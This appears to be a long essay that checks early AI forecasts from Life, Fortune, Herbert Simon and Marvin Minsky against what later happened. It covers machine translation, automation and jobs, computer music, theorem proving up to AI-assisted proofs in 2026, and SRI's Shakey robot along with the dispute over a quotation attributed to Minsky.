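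On that 2026 test, according to *In the Blind* (2026), human annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49.1 percent of them as major. That is about five and a half errors per item checked. The total combines strong and weak systems, so it is a poor measure of the best ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead ranks the entries with an automatic judge. Machine translations that people had edited had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. This is weaker evidence than the human markings, because an automatic judge may give better scores to text that stays close to the structure of the original.

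The sceptics also got some things wrong. Bar-Hillel (1962) thought it almost certain that automatic translation, even of scientific material, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. For widely used languages, that was wrong by 2024 at the latest. Bar-Hillel also described a view that held up well, that the field was stuck without "a radical change in the whole approach".

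Dostert's deadline was 1959. If useful translation of general text arrived with the neural systems of 2016, it came 57 years late. That figure could reasonably be a decade lower if the rougher statistical systems count as useful. Life set no deadline for translating Russian, but on the same reckoning the ability arrived 55 years after the article. "Complete mastery" of language is harder to judge. Language models now converse and translate fluently, which most readers in 1961 would probably have accepted as mastery, but annotators still mark errors, which count against the word "complete".

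### The automation scare

Young's forecast about middle managers was part of a broader alarm about automation. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Commentary's *Automation and the State* cites a government estimate that automation eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, though others disputed it.

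Young's claim was fairly ordinary for its time. Michael (1962) wrote *Cybernation*, a widely discussed pamphlet on computers and automation whose sections on unemployment included one on middle management. A response in *Dissent*, also titled *Cybernation*, suggested that the real question would "very soon" be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all.

Newsweek put "The Challenge of Automation" on its cover in January 1965. Press's *The Challenge of Automation, 1965* reprints a column by Kevin Maney that quotes the story. New York City had lost 5,000 elevator operator jobs since 1960, but to automatic elevators rather than computers. Newsweek also forecast that if America could adjust, it would become a place "where the livin' is easy", with portable translators and a telephone link to a computer for shopping and banking from home, all of which eventually arrived.

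Three months later, Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that Joseph Froomkin, an economist at IBM, expected a 20-hour working week, "perhaps within a century". Unnamed "radical prophets" predicted that as little as 2 percent of the work force would have jobs. Time was less cautious about managers, stating that many middle management jobs "will go to computers". It also forecast, without hedging, that computers would automatically translate foreign languages on worldwide satellite television, but gave no date more specific than "the years to come". ALPAC's report on machine translation came out the following year.

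In the same story, however, Time noted that computers had so far hardly changed total unemployment, and that they had often changed the kind of work people did without reducing the amount. Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that the share of the population in farming had fallen from half to 7 percent in seventy years, and that society had found other uses for the people who left.

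### Jobs and managers since 1961

The calmer view proved more accurate. The work force has not shrunk to anything near 2 percent. About 66 million Americans had jobs in 1961, and more than 160 million did by the mid-2020s. Unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in 1961 and 3.5 percent in 1969, after most of a decade of warnings, although a booming economy and the Vietnam War helped bring it down. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

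Froomkin's forecast is for 2065. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) gives the average working week as 34.2 hours, so with half of the forecast's 100 years gone, the week still had to fall by 14 hours. Time (2015) looked back at its own story and found that Americans as a whole were working more than before computers arrived, largely because many more women had taken jobs, although men's average hours had fallen slightly.

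Managers did not become obsolete. Official surveys counted about 7 million managers, officials and proprietors in 1960, or 11 percent of workers. The categories have changed since then, but by the early 2020s management occupations covered nearly 20 million people, or about 12 percent. These totals include chief executives and restaurant managers, so they don't show exactly what happened to middle managers. Many large companies did cut layers of middle management in the 1980s and 1990s. Computers probably took over much of the routine reporting and scheduling, as Young expected, but managers kept the rest of the job, which is mostly dealing with people.

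Productivity figures also count against the idea that machines were rapidly replacing people. If far fewer workers were producing the same goods, output per hour should have risen sharply. It grew nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter century before 1973, but only about half as fast over the next two decades, while computers spread through offices. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth picked up for about ten years from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, which is unremarkable for the period as a whole.

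Very little of this record is about AI. For most of these decades, computers changed office work through payroll programs, databases, spreadsheets and email, all of which follow instructions that people wrote. Language models became common at work only after 2022. The national figures for late 2026 rule out a general collapse in employment, but severe losses in a single occupation could easily be too small to show up in them. In 1966 ALPAC estimated that the whole American translation industry employed fewer than 5,000 people. If machines had replaced all of them that year, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

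## Fortune, 1964: whether the computer would outwit man

Three years after Life's feature, Fortune ran a longer article on the same subject as part of a series on computers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) drew on more than a dozen named researchers, several of whom disagreed with one another. Most of its forecasts can therefore be traced to a particular person, and several include a date, which makes them much easier to check than Life's.

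### What people feared and what Burck found

Burck described three fears about computers. The first was mass unemployment, which he dealt with in a few lines because an earlier article in the series had covered it. He expected the computer to be remembered for keeping the American economy growing. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people would have a humiliating place in the world. The third was that the machines' neat answers would tempt people to hand over moral and social decisions to them.

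Burck thought this last fear would be academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be better too. That doesn't follow, since a machine could reason very well and still pursue the wrong aim. The psychologist Ulric Neisser came close to this objection later in the article, arguing that human thought serves many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem it is given. He thought this was harmless in technical work but dangerous if people used computers for military, moral or government decisions.

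Researchers had a fair number of working programs. BASEBALL, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, answered questions in English about American League teams. SAD SAM, by Robert Lindsay of the University of Texas, built a model of a family and worked out how its members were related. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how an investment officer chose securities and turned the steps into a program, which in several tests predicted the officer's portfolios down to the number of shares. But each program handled one small subject, and Burck reported relatively little progress in getting machines to form concepts and generalise. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared the field to pioneers at the edge of a new continent: "We have tested our axes on twigs, and made ladders and boats of paper."

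Life had listed "Beatnik poems" among the things computers could already write, and Burck printed one. R. M. Worthy's team at a California company had sorted several thousand words into groups, and the computer picked words at random to fill set sentence patterns. One line reads, "Yes, I am not the jade organ's leather programer's recipe."

Burck's main reason for not worrying came from Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program by then beat him consistently. Samuel attributed this to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed. He insisted that a computer could do nothing until people had shown it how to proceed, so people would have to understand a skill before a machine could acquire it, and they would stay in charge. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, an artificial brain that acted independently, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

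Burck also estimated that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars (10¹⁸), at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But by his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion. The total reaches a quintillion dollars only if every cell connects to every other, which takes about 10²⁰ connections. The parts would have been affordable at $10.5 billion, less than half the cost of the Apollo programme. The real obstacle was the one Samuel named, that nobody knew how the brain was wired.

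Burck thought the warnings about handing decisions to machines were one-sided but worth heeding. He expected competition to keep businesses sensible, because a company that left its judgment to a computer would be an easy target for smarter rivals. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024), Fortune's look back at the article, presents this point as a warning to businesses, but Burck meant it mainly as a reassurance. Kahn also credits AI researchers in general with predicting an era of "intelligent problem-solving machines", a prediction Burck attributed to Marvin Minsky alone. These changes can make the 1964 forecasts sound more alarming and more widely shared than they were.

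### The forecasts in the article

Simon's forecasts of 1957, which Burck repeated, need a fuller treatment than a table allows. These are the other main ones:

| Forecast | Source given | Deadline | Hedges | Arrival and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can hold "a reasonable conversation" | Minsky, quoted | 1974 | "may"; "if we loaf, we may never have it" | 2022, 48 years |
| Businessmen discuss tasks with computers almost as they do with employees | Samuel, apparently, in paraphrase | 1984 | "may", "or so" | 2022, 38 years |
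| Computers mass-produce popular tunes more cheaply than songwriters | None | 1984 | "or so" | 2024, 40 years |
| Computers are smarter than men | Minsky, in paraphrase | 1994 | "in many ways" | Too vague to score |
| A program lets a machine do practically everything a brain can | Newell and Simon, in paraphrase | None | None | No deadline |

The two arrivals in 2022 refer to the release of ChatGPT, the first program that large numbers of people could talk to about almost anything. All three forecasts with a lag were decades early, so good sourcing did not make them accurate, though it did preserve the experts' hedges. The only forecast that uses the word "doubtless" is the one about tunes, for which Burck named no expert.

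### Simon's four forecasts of 1957

Herbert Simon announced his forecasts on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Simon gave the talk, but he and Allen Newell wrote it together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The blog Conversable Economist quotes it at length. Simon expected that within ten years:

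1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists would write most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

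The deadline was therefore November 1967. Simon did not qualify any of the four forecasts with "may" or "perhaps", although he warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. He then claimed that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems that human minds had tackled.

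The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In his *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people use them about human beings.

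By 1964 the forecasts had three years left to come true, and Simon told Fortune that he stood by them. In his summary, Burck left out some of the wording that made them testable. He wrote of "music of aesthetic value" without mentioning that critics were supposed to accept it, and he wrote that most psychological theories "could be expressed" in programs, a much weaker claim than the original forecast. Burck also reported that no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice.

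A computer finally beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years later than forecast. The forecast about psychology also missed its deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein expected to find early converts at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, but its annual reports showed that it was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. The centre had a computer, but in 1965–66 debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours it ran in an average week. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Most still don't write their theories as programs. Some of those theories might count as "qualitative statements" about programs, but that phrase is too vague to determine when the forecast came true.

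Simon never withdrew the forecasts. In an email exchange with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point if success means naming things that machines would eventually do, but the date he gave was much too early.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his other famous forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Read on its own, the sentence looks like a forecast of human-level machines with robot bodies by 1980.

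The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still have. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough, unpredictable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have been forecasting a human-level machine.

That conclusion is probably too generous, because comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or dig 2 metres of ditch, while a person can write 5 letters or dig 1 metre. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to dig a metre it could have written 50 letters, while the person could have written only 5. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to dig.

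Simon could therefore believe, without contradicting himself, that machines would be able to do every job and that people would go on doing many of them. He began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically", which suggests that he believed both. In context, he made a very bold claim about what machines could do and a moderate one about employment.

The moderate claim did better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) found that the essay's predictions about the division of labour held up "remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. Language models have since taken on much of the problem-solving that Simon left to people, so his examples of physical work now look safer than his examples of mental work. The bold claim has still not come true, since no machine in late 2026 can do all the work that people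 do, particularly with their hands. That makes the forecast at least 46 years late.

### Machine-made music

By the time Simon spoke in 1957, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. For much of the piece, the computer generated random numbers that stood for notes and rejected any notes that broke rules of harmony and counterpoint. In the last movement, it chose each note using probabilities that depended on the preceding notes. Simon cited a "competent judge's" opinion that ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. Burck reported that repeated hearings "tend to induce exasperation".

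Popular songs seemed easier. In 1956 two engineers had a Datatron computer compose the tune of "Push-Button Bertha", and a songwriter wrote the words. Burck knew that programmers could turn out jingles without much trouble, so he had some reason to expect mass production by about 1984. But he thought teaching a computer to compose serious music would take more talent, time and money than writing the music.

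In 1984 pop musicians relied heavily on computers and drum machines, but mostly to play music that people had composed. The best composing programs of the next decade were for classical music. David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote one that broke a composer's works into fragments and recombined them according to that composer's habits. At a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, a pianist played a piece by Bach, one in Bach's style by Cope's program, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music there. The audience thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

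If that counts as acceptance by critics, Simon's forecast about music came true 30 years late. The case for counting it is weaker than it sounds, because the program worked from Bach's own music, Cope chose which of its pieces the public heard, and listeners who were fooled about who wrote a piece did not necessarily think it was a fine one.

Producing Burck's tunes required a different kind of machine, one that could make a finished recording with a singer. OpenAI's Jukebox did a rough version of this in 2020. It compressed recordings into strings of codes, learned to predict each code from the ones before it, and turned the new strings it generated into sound. It took about nine hours to make a minute of music. By the spring of 2024, the companies Suno and Udio let the public generate complete songs with vocals within about a minute of typing a request.

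Suno reported in November 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made music with it. Its ten-dollar monthly plan allowed about 500 songs, or two cents each. That month, the streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. Deezer estimated that these tracks made up only about 0.5 percent of its streams, and considered up to 70 percent of those streams fraudulent, played by software rather than people.

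Burck forecast production and cost, not popularity, so 2024 is a fair date of arrival, 40 years late. Kahn reached a similar verdict that year, finding the forecast off "by at least a factor of three". Burck was also wrong about the difficulty of instructing the machine. He assumed that somebody would have to write out the rules of good music, but the developers of song generators trained networks on recordings instead.

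### From theorem provers to the Robbins conjecture

Simon's forecast about mathematics has the longest history, and how late it came true depends on how much the computer must contribute. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell had designed before the forecast, mostly proved theorems that Whitehead and Russell had already proved in *Principia Mathematica*. Burck noted that at least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than theirs. In the late 1950s the logician Hao Wang wrote a faster program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in a few minutes, but these were not new either.

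A program did help to prove something new before Simon's deadline. In 1966 a group in Princeton was using SAM, an interactive prover that let a mathematician guide the search, when it produced a result that settled an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. The result, which specialists still call SAM's lemma, was new but is hard to describe as important.

The first famous theorem proved with the help of a computer was the four-colour theorem, in 1976. It had been a conjecture since 1852, and it states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They proved that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then confirmed that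 a map containing it needs only four colours if a slightly smaller map does. The smallest five-colour map would therefore have to contain one of the arrangements but could not, so no such map exists.

The computer spent more than a thousand hours on checks that no person could have done by hand. But Appel and Haken had devised the argument and specified exactly what to check, so the computer discovered nothing itself.

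In 1996 a computer did find a proof that people had looked for and missed. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave his program EQP a question that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Write + for "or" and n for "not". In ordinary logic,

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The first inner term, n(x + y), is true when x and y are both false. The second, n(x + n(y)), is true when x is false and y is true. So one of them is true exactly when x is false, and the outer n reverses that to give x. Robbins asked whether this equation, along with the rules that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter, implies all the other laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

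EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after searching for about eight days, and the proof was short enough for people to check. The mathematician Steve Winker had already reduced the conjecture to a simpler problem, which EQP solved, but the computer did the search itself. Still, few mathematicians outside the area had heard of the conjecture.

### The AI proofs of 2026

For most of the next three decades, computers contributed to mathematics mainly by checking, calculating and searching for examples. That changed quickly once language models became good at reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in July 2025. That October, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a question about optimisation that had been open since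 1983. ChatGPT repeatedly produced wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu fed the correct parts back to it and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours, and the full result a few days later.

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof posed ten research-level questions, and models solved more than half of them within a week. But in April, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single result was "a world-beating breakthrough".

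Then, in May, OpenAI's AI resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a user told a publicly available OpenAI model to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and it produced a proof after one hour. Anthropic's Claude Fable, working alone, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about when a certain kind of algebraic formula can be reversed. The question had been open since 1939, and mathematicians verified the answer by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

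In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question with a million-dollar prize about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the method relied on a term that the official problem includes but most experts leave out, so some experts may consider using it a loophole.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was more famous than any of these. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

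ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s where the function equals zero has a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula estimates their number to within about 1.1 million.

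In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt improved a related result, a long-standing lower bound on the share of the zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results on one day, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which states that no zeros lie in a strip at the edge of the region where they could lie. Number theorists who worked through the proof found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

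On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checker confirms only that the steps are valid, so people also had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they completed both checks within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

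Alpöge guided the work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also admitted presenting the complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Samuel had told Fortune's readers that this could not happen, because people would have to understand how to do something before a machine could do it.

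The table measures each milestone against Simon's deadline of 1967.

| What the computer has to do | First clear case | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Help to prove any new theorem | SAM's lemma, 1966 | None |
| Check the cases in a famous proof | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 9 years |
| Find a proof that specialists had missed | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 29 years |
| Settle a famous conjecture | Several, 2026 | 59 years |

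Simon predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an "important" theorem, so checking cases is not enough, and neither is SAM's lemma. Someone who considers the Robbins conjecture important could argue that the prediction came true 29 years late. The fairer figure is 59 years, since nobody disputes the importance of the Riemann hypothesis. The figure is the same if the machine must work without a human partner, because Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture alone in the same year.

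A very strict reader could also require the machine to think of the theorem itself, as "discover" may imply, but people had posed all of these conjectures. The closest case is probably from October 2025, when mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, for one kind of pattern in the ways of shuffling a set of items. Its answer contained large, highly regular structures called hypercubes, which nobody had asked for or expected, though it was the mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, who noticed them.

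Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem was decades too early, but experts' forecasts in 2026 were too late. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 percent chance that another million-dollar problem would be solved by the end of the year.

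## Life, 1970: Shakey and a human-level machine within eight years

On 20 November 1970, nine years after Warren Young's feature on thinking machines, *Life* published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Young had named no expert for his forecasts, whereas Darrach attributed the boldest forecast in his article to Marvin Minsky, who supposedly expected a machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years. People still cite the quotation as an example of early AI hype, but Minsky denied having said it.

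### The robot and the forecasts

The article opens at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, where a scientist types an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot, a box on wheels with a camera on top, rolls down a corridor "at about four miles an hour" and stops at each open door to look inside. In the fourth room it finds the block on a platform a foot high. Its wheels are too small to climb the platform, so it pushes a ramp across the room to it. The robot then detects a gap at one corner, nudges the ramp until the gap closes, drives up and pushes the block off. Darrach thought the task would challenge a lively four-year-old.

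Darrach wrote that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, drilling cores and laying planks across crevices. With "very little change" it could work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines. Minsky's machine, according to him, would know how to read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car, have a fight and "play office politics". It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. When Darrach checked this timetable with other researchers, many found it somewhat wishful and said "give us 15 years", but he reported that all of them agreed the machine was coming.

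| Forecast | Source given | Deadline | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with average human intelligence | Minsky, quoted | 1978 | None |
| The same machine | "Many" unnamed researchers | 1985 | None |
| Chess programs "master the masters" | None | 1975 | "probably" |
| Computers write their own programs in any field | Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, in paraphrase | None | "reasonably near future" |
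| A robot explores the moon alone for months | Unclear, perhaps the heads of the SRI project | None | "Armed with the right devices" |

The article contains a good deal of caution alongside its forecast that a machine would read Shakespeare within eight years, but people who quote it usually leave the caution out. Darrach wrote that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language, had trouble telling spoken words from noise, and could not learn by reading a book. The robot understood about 100 written words. Seymour Papert, who was working with Minsky on a program to understand nursery rhymes, said a computer needed a whole page of instructions to understand that Mary, who "had a little lamb", had not eaten it. Darrach reported that many computer scientists dismissed talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla", and he described most of these sceptics as engineers preoccupied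 with hardware.

### How Shakey saw, planned and moved

Shakey was the robot's real name. Charles Rosen's group at SRI built it to combine vision, reasoning, planning and language in one machine. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe it as an electronics rack on wheels, with no arm, that communicated by radio with a large computer. The group finished a first version in 1969 and a second, with a new computer and almost entirely new programs, in 1971. Darrach's article appeared between the two.

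*An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) reports that Shakey's television camera had 240 lines and 16 shades of grey. An optical range finder measured distances from 3 to 30 feet to within about 10 percent, so at 20 feet it could be wrong by two feet, the width of the robot. To interpret a picture, the program divided it into patches of even brightness and merged the ones that seemed to belong together. It then used their shape, brightness and position to decide which were floor, wall or the side of a box.

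Shakey operated in real rooms, but the researchers made its visual task as easy as they could. *Shakey the Robot* (1984), Nilsson's collection of the project's reports, describes the objects as plain boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white. Black paint would have shown up better on camera, but the range finder needed surfaces that reflected its light. The walls and floor were light, with a dark baseboard where they met, and the overhead lighting almost eliminated shadows. Even with these simplifications, the researchers called their first step towards general vision "very small indeed". Darrach, however, told his readers that a few more equations would let the robot recognise a familiar face every time.

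The computer kept a model of the rooms as a list of logical statements, for example that box 1 was in room 2, that a certain door joined rooms 1 and 2, and that the door was open. In the first version, a theorem-proving program made the plans, and it needed a surprising number of these statements. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room and close a window. The program was given the fact that the window was open at the start, but it could not infer that the window was still open after the robot had moved. Somebody had to add a rule that moving does not close windows, and similar rules for everything else that moving leaves unchanged.

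The second version used a planner called STRIPS, which avoided most of this bookkeeping. STRIPS described each action with three lists: the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts the action makes false, and the facts it makes true. It treated everything else as unchanged.

Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and a box is in room 2. Door D joins the rooms, and door E leads out of room 2 on the far side. A researcher asks Shakey to block door E with the box. STRIPS works backwards from that goal. The "block" action would achieve it, but Shakey and the box must both be in room 2. The box is already there, so the next goal is to get Shakey into room 2. Shakey can get there through door D, but must be next to the door first. It can go to door D straight away.

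| Step | Must be true first | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to door D | Shakey is in room 1; D leads out of room 1 and is clear | Shakey is at its old position | Shakey is next to D |
| 2. Go through door D | Shakey is in room 1 and next to D; D is clear | Shakey is in room 1 | Shakey is in room 2 |
| 3. Block door E with the box | Shakey and the box are in room 2; E is clear | E is clear; the box is at its old position | The box blocks E |

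STRIPS could then replace the particular rooms, doors and box with blanks and save the plan. If Shakey later had to block a different door, STRIPS could fill in the blanks instead of making a new plan.

Crossing a room also required a route around the furniture. For this the group invented a method called A*, which gives each point n that the search has reached a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the length of the path to that point and h is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance. The search continues from the point with the lowest score. A point 6 feet from the start with an estimated 10 feet left scores 16. Another point, 3 feet from the start with an estimated 15 feet left, scores 18, so the search tries the first one. As long as h is never more than the actual distance left, the first complete route that the search selects is the shortest. Most route-finding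 programs for maps now use some variant of A*.

A program called PLANEX carried out the plan one action at a time and checked the result before going on. Individual actions could also recover from small errors. To go through a door, Shakey ran down a list of conditions:

1. If it was in front of an open door, it drove through.
2. If it was only near an open door, it lined itself up.
3. If it was near the door but did not know whether it was open, it took a picture.
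4. If the door was closed, it reported failure.
5. Otherwise, it went to the door.

After each response it started again from the top, so if it lined up badly, it tried again. Wheel slip also made Shakey lose track of its position. When the estimated error grew too large, it photographed a corner or a door frame and corrected its position from the picture.

Nilsson's collection describes an experiment the group planned for this version. Shakey would have to pass through an unexplored room on its way to block a door, and the researchers would put a box in its path that was not in the program's model. When the camera detected the box, the program would add it to the model and mark the way as blocked. PLANEX would then search for other rooms and doors that fitted the blanks in the saved plan, and send Shakey through a fourth room instead.

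### What the robot could do in 1970

Most of this ability to check and recover came with the second version, a year after the Life article. In July 1970 Rosen described the first version doing the same task that opens Darrach's story. Shakey could plan to use a ramp to reach a box on a platform, which was impressive for the time, but it "quite often fails" because it did not check whether the ramp or the box was in the right place. According to Raphael, a long plan had "virtually no chance" of working. The 1970 system was therefore not equipped for the most lifelike moment in Darrach's scene, when the robot spots the gap and nudges the ramp until the gap closes. Darrach also wrote that if somebody moved the platform, the robot would find it and carry on.

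The walk down the corridor is doubtful for a different reason. In February 1972 Raphael gave "go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway" as an example of a task that the group could not properly express to its planner. A goal had to describe the final state of the world, and a plan could not include an instruction to repeat something at each door. A programmer could have written a special routine for the task, but Raphael listed such tasks as future work.

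Shakey was also extremely slow. Moravec writes in *Robot* (1998) that on a very good day it could make and carry out a plan "over a period of hours". Kuipers and colleagues estimate that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in its working life. At Darrach's figure of four miles an hour, a kilometre would take less than ten minutes.

The moon passage may have started with Rosen's description of an ideal remote machine, which would obey commands such as building a bridge across a crevice. Rosen had written that the state of the art did not allow it. The Soviet Union landed the rover Lunokhod 1 on the moon three days before the date on Darrach's article, and a crew on Earth steered it by television for about ten months. NASA's Perseverance, on Mars since 2021, does most of its driving with its own navigation software, but engineers still choose its destinations and plan its work. As far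 as is publicly known, no rover has explored another world for months without instructions, so this forecast has not come true after 56 years.

Robots did eventually patrol corridors. By November 2014, three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had autonomously travelled a combined 1,000 kilometres through its buildings. Warehouse robots also became common, but they came from later projects with far better sensors and computers, not from "very little change" to Shakey. The Computer History Museum, which now displays Shakey, calls it "not a practical tool" but credits the project with advances in AI.

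### The disputed quotation

Researchers objected strongly to the article, and Muehlhauser collects accounts of this from three later books. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, says AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies". Bertram Raphael told her that Darrach had spent a lot of time with the team and won its trust, but that the team was changing computers throughout his visits and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. McCorduck adds that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast of three to eight years. In an interview for David Stork's 1997 book about HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

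SRI's own papers support Raphael's account of the computers. Rosen wrote in July 1970 that a new system was "now being installed", and Darrach's article gave the size of Shakey's "brain" as more than 7 million bits, which fits the new computer. According to Raphael, that computer had about 200,000 words of 36 bits each, or 7.2 million bits, while the old one had 64,000 words of 24 bits, or about 1.5 million. So Darrach was describing the new machine, for which the team was still rewriting the robot's programs. The ramp task had worked on the old machine, and SRI had photographed the task in October 1969. Darrach may have put the scene together from pictures, a film and what people told him, but that is a guess.

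Some of his errors are indisputable. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, whereas SRI's *Shakey the Robot* and the project's technical reports use "Shakey". He also called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". These mistakes make it easier to believe that he misreported a conversation, but they don't prove he invented one.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which suggests the 1990s. Fortune's 1964 paraphrase of him also pointed to the 1990s. A forecast of 1973 to 1978 would have been a big change from these. But he had also told Fortune that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation by 1974, so he did sometimes give short deadlines.

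His later recollections are weaker evidence. In the interview for Stork's book, he said that at the time he had thought, like John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, and none of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky also recalled telling Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, that computers in 2001 would speak clearly but probably not understand much of what they said. That forecast was cautious and fairly good, but he was recalling it after he knew the outcome.

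Other remarks by Minsky changed as people repeated them. In Life, he says of computers that have taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." American Heritage (2001) has him saying, apparently in 1967, that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". The second version adds a deadline and rules out what the first called possible.

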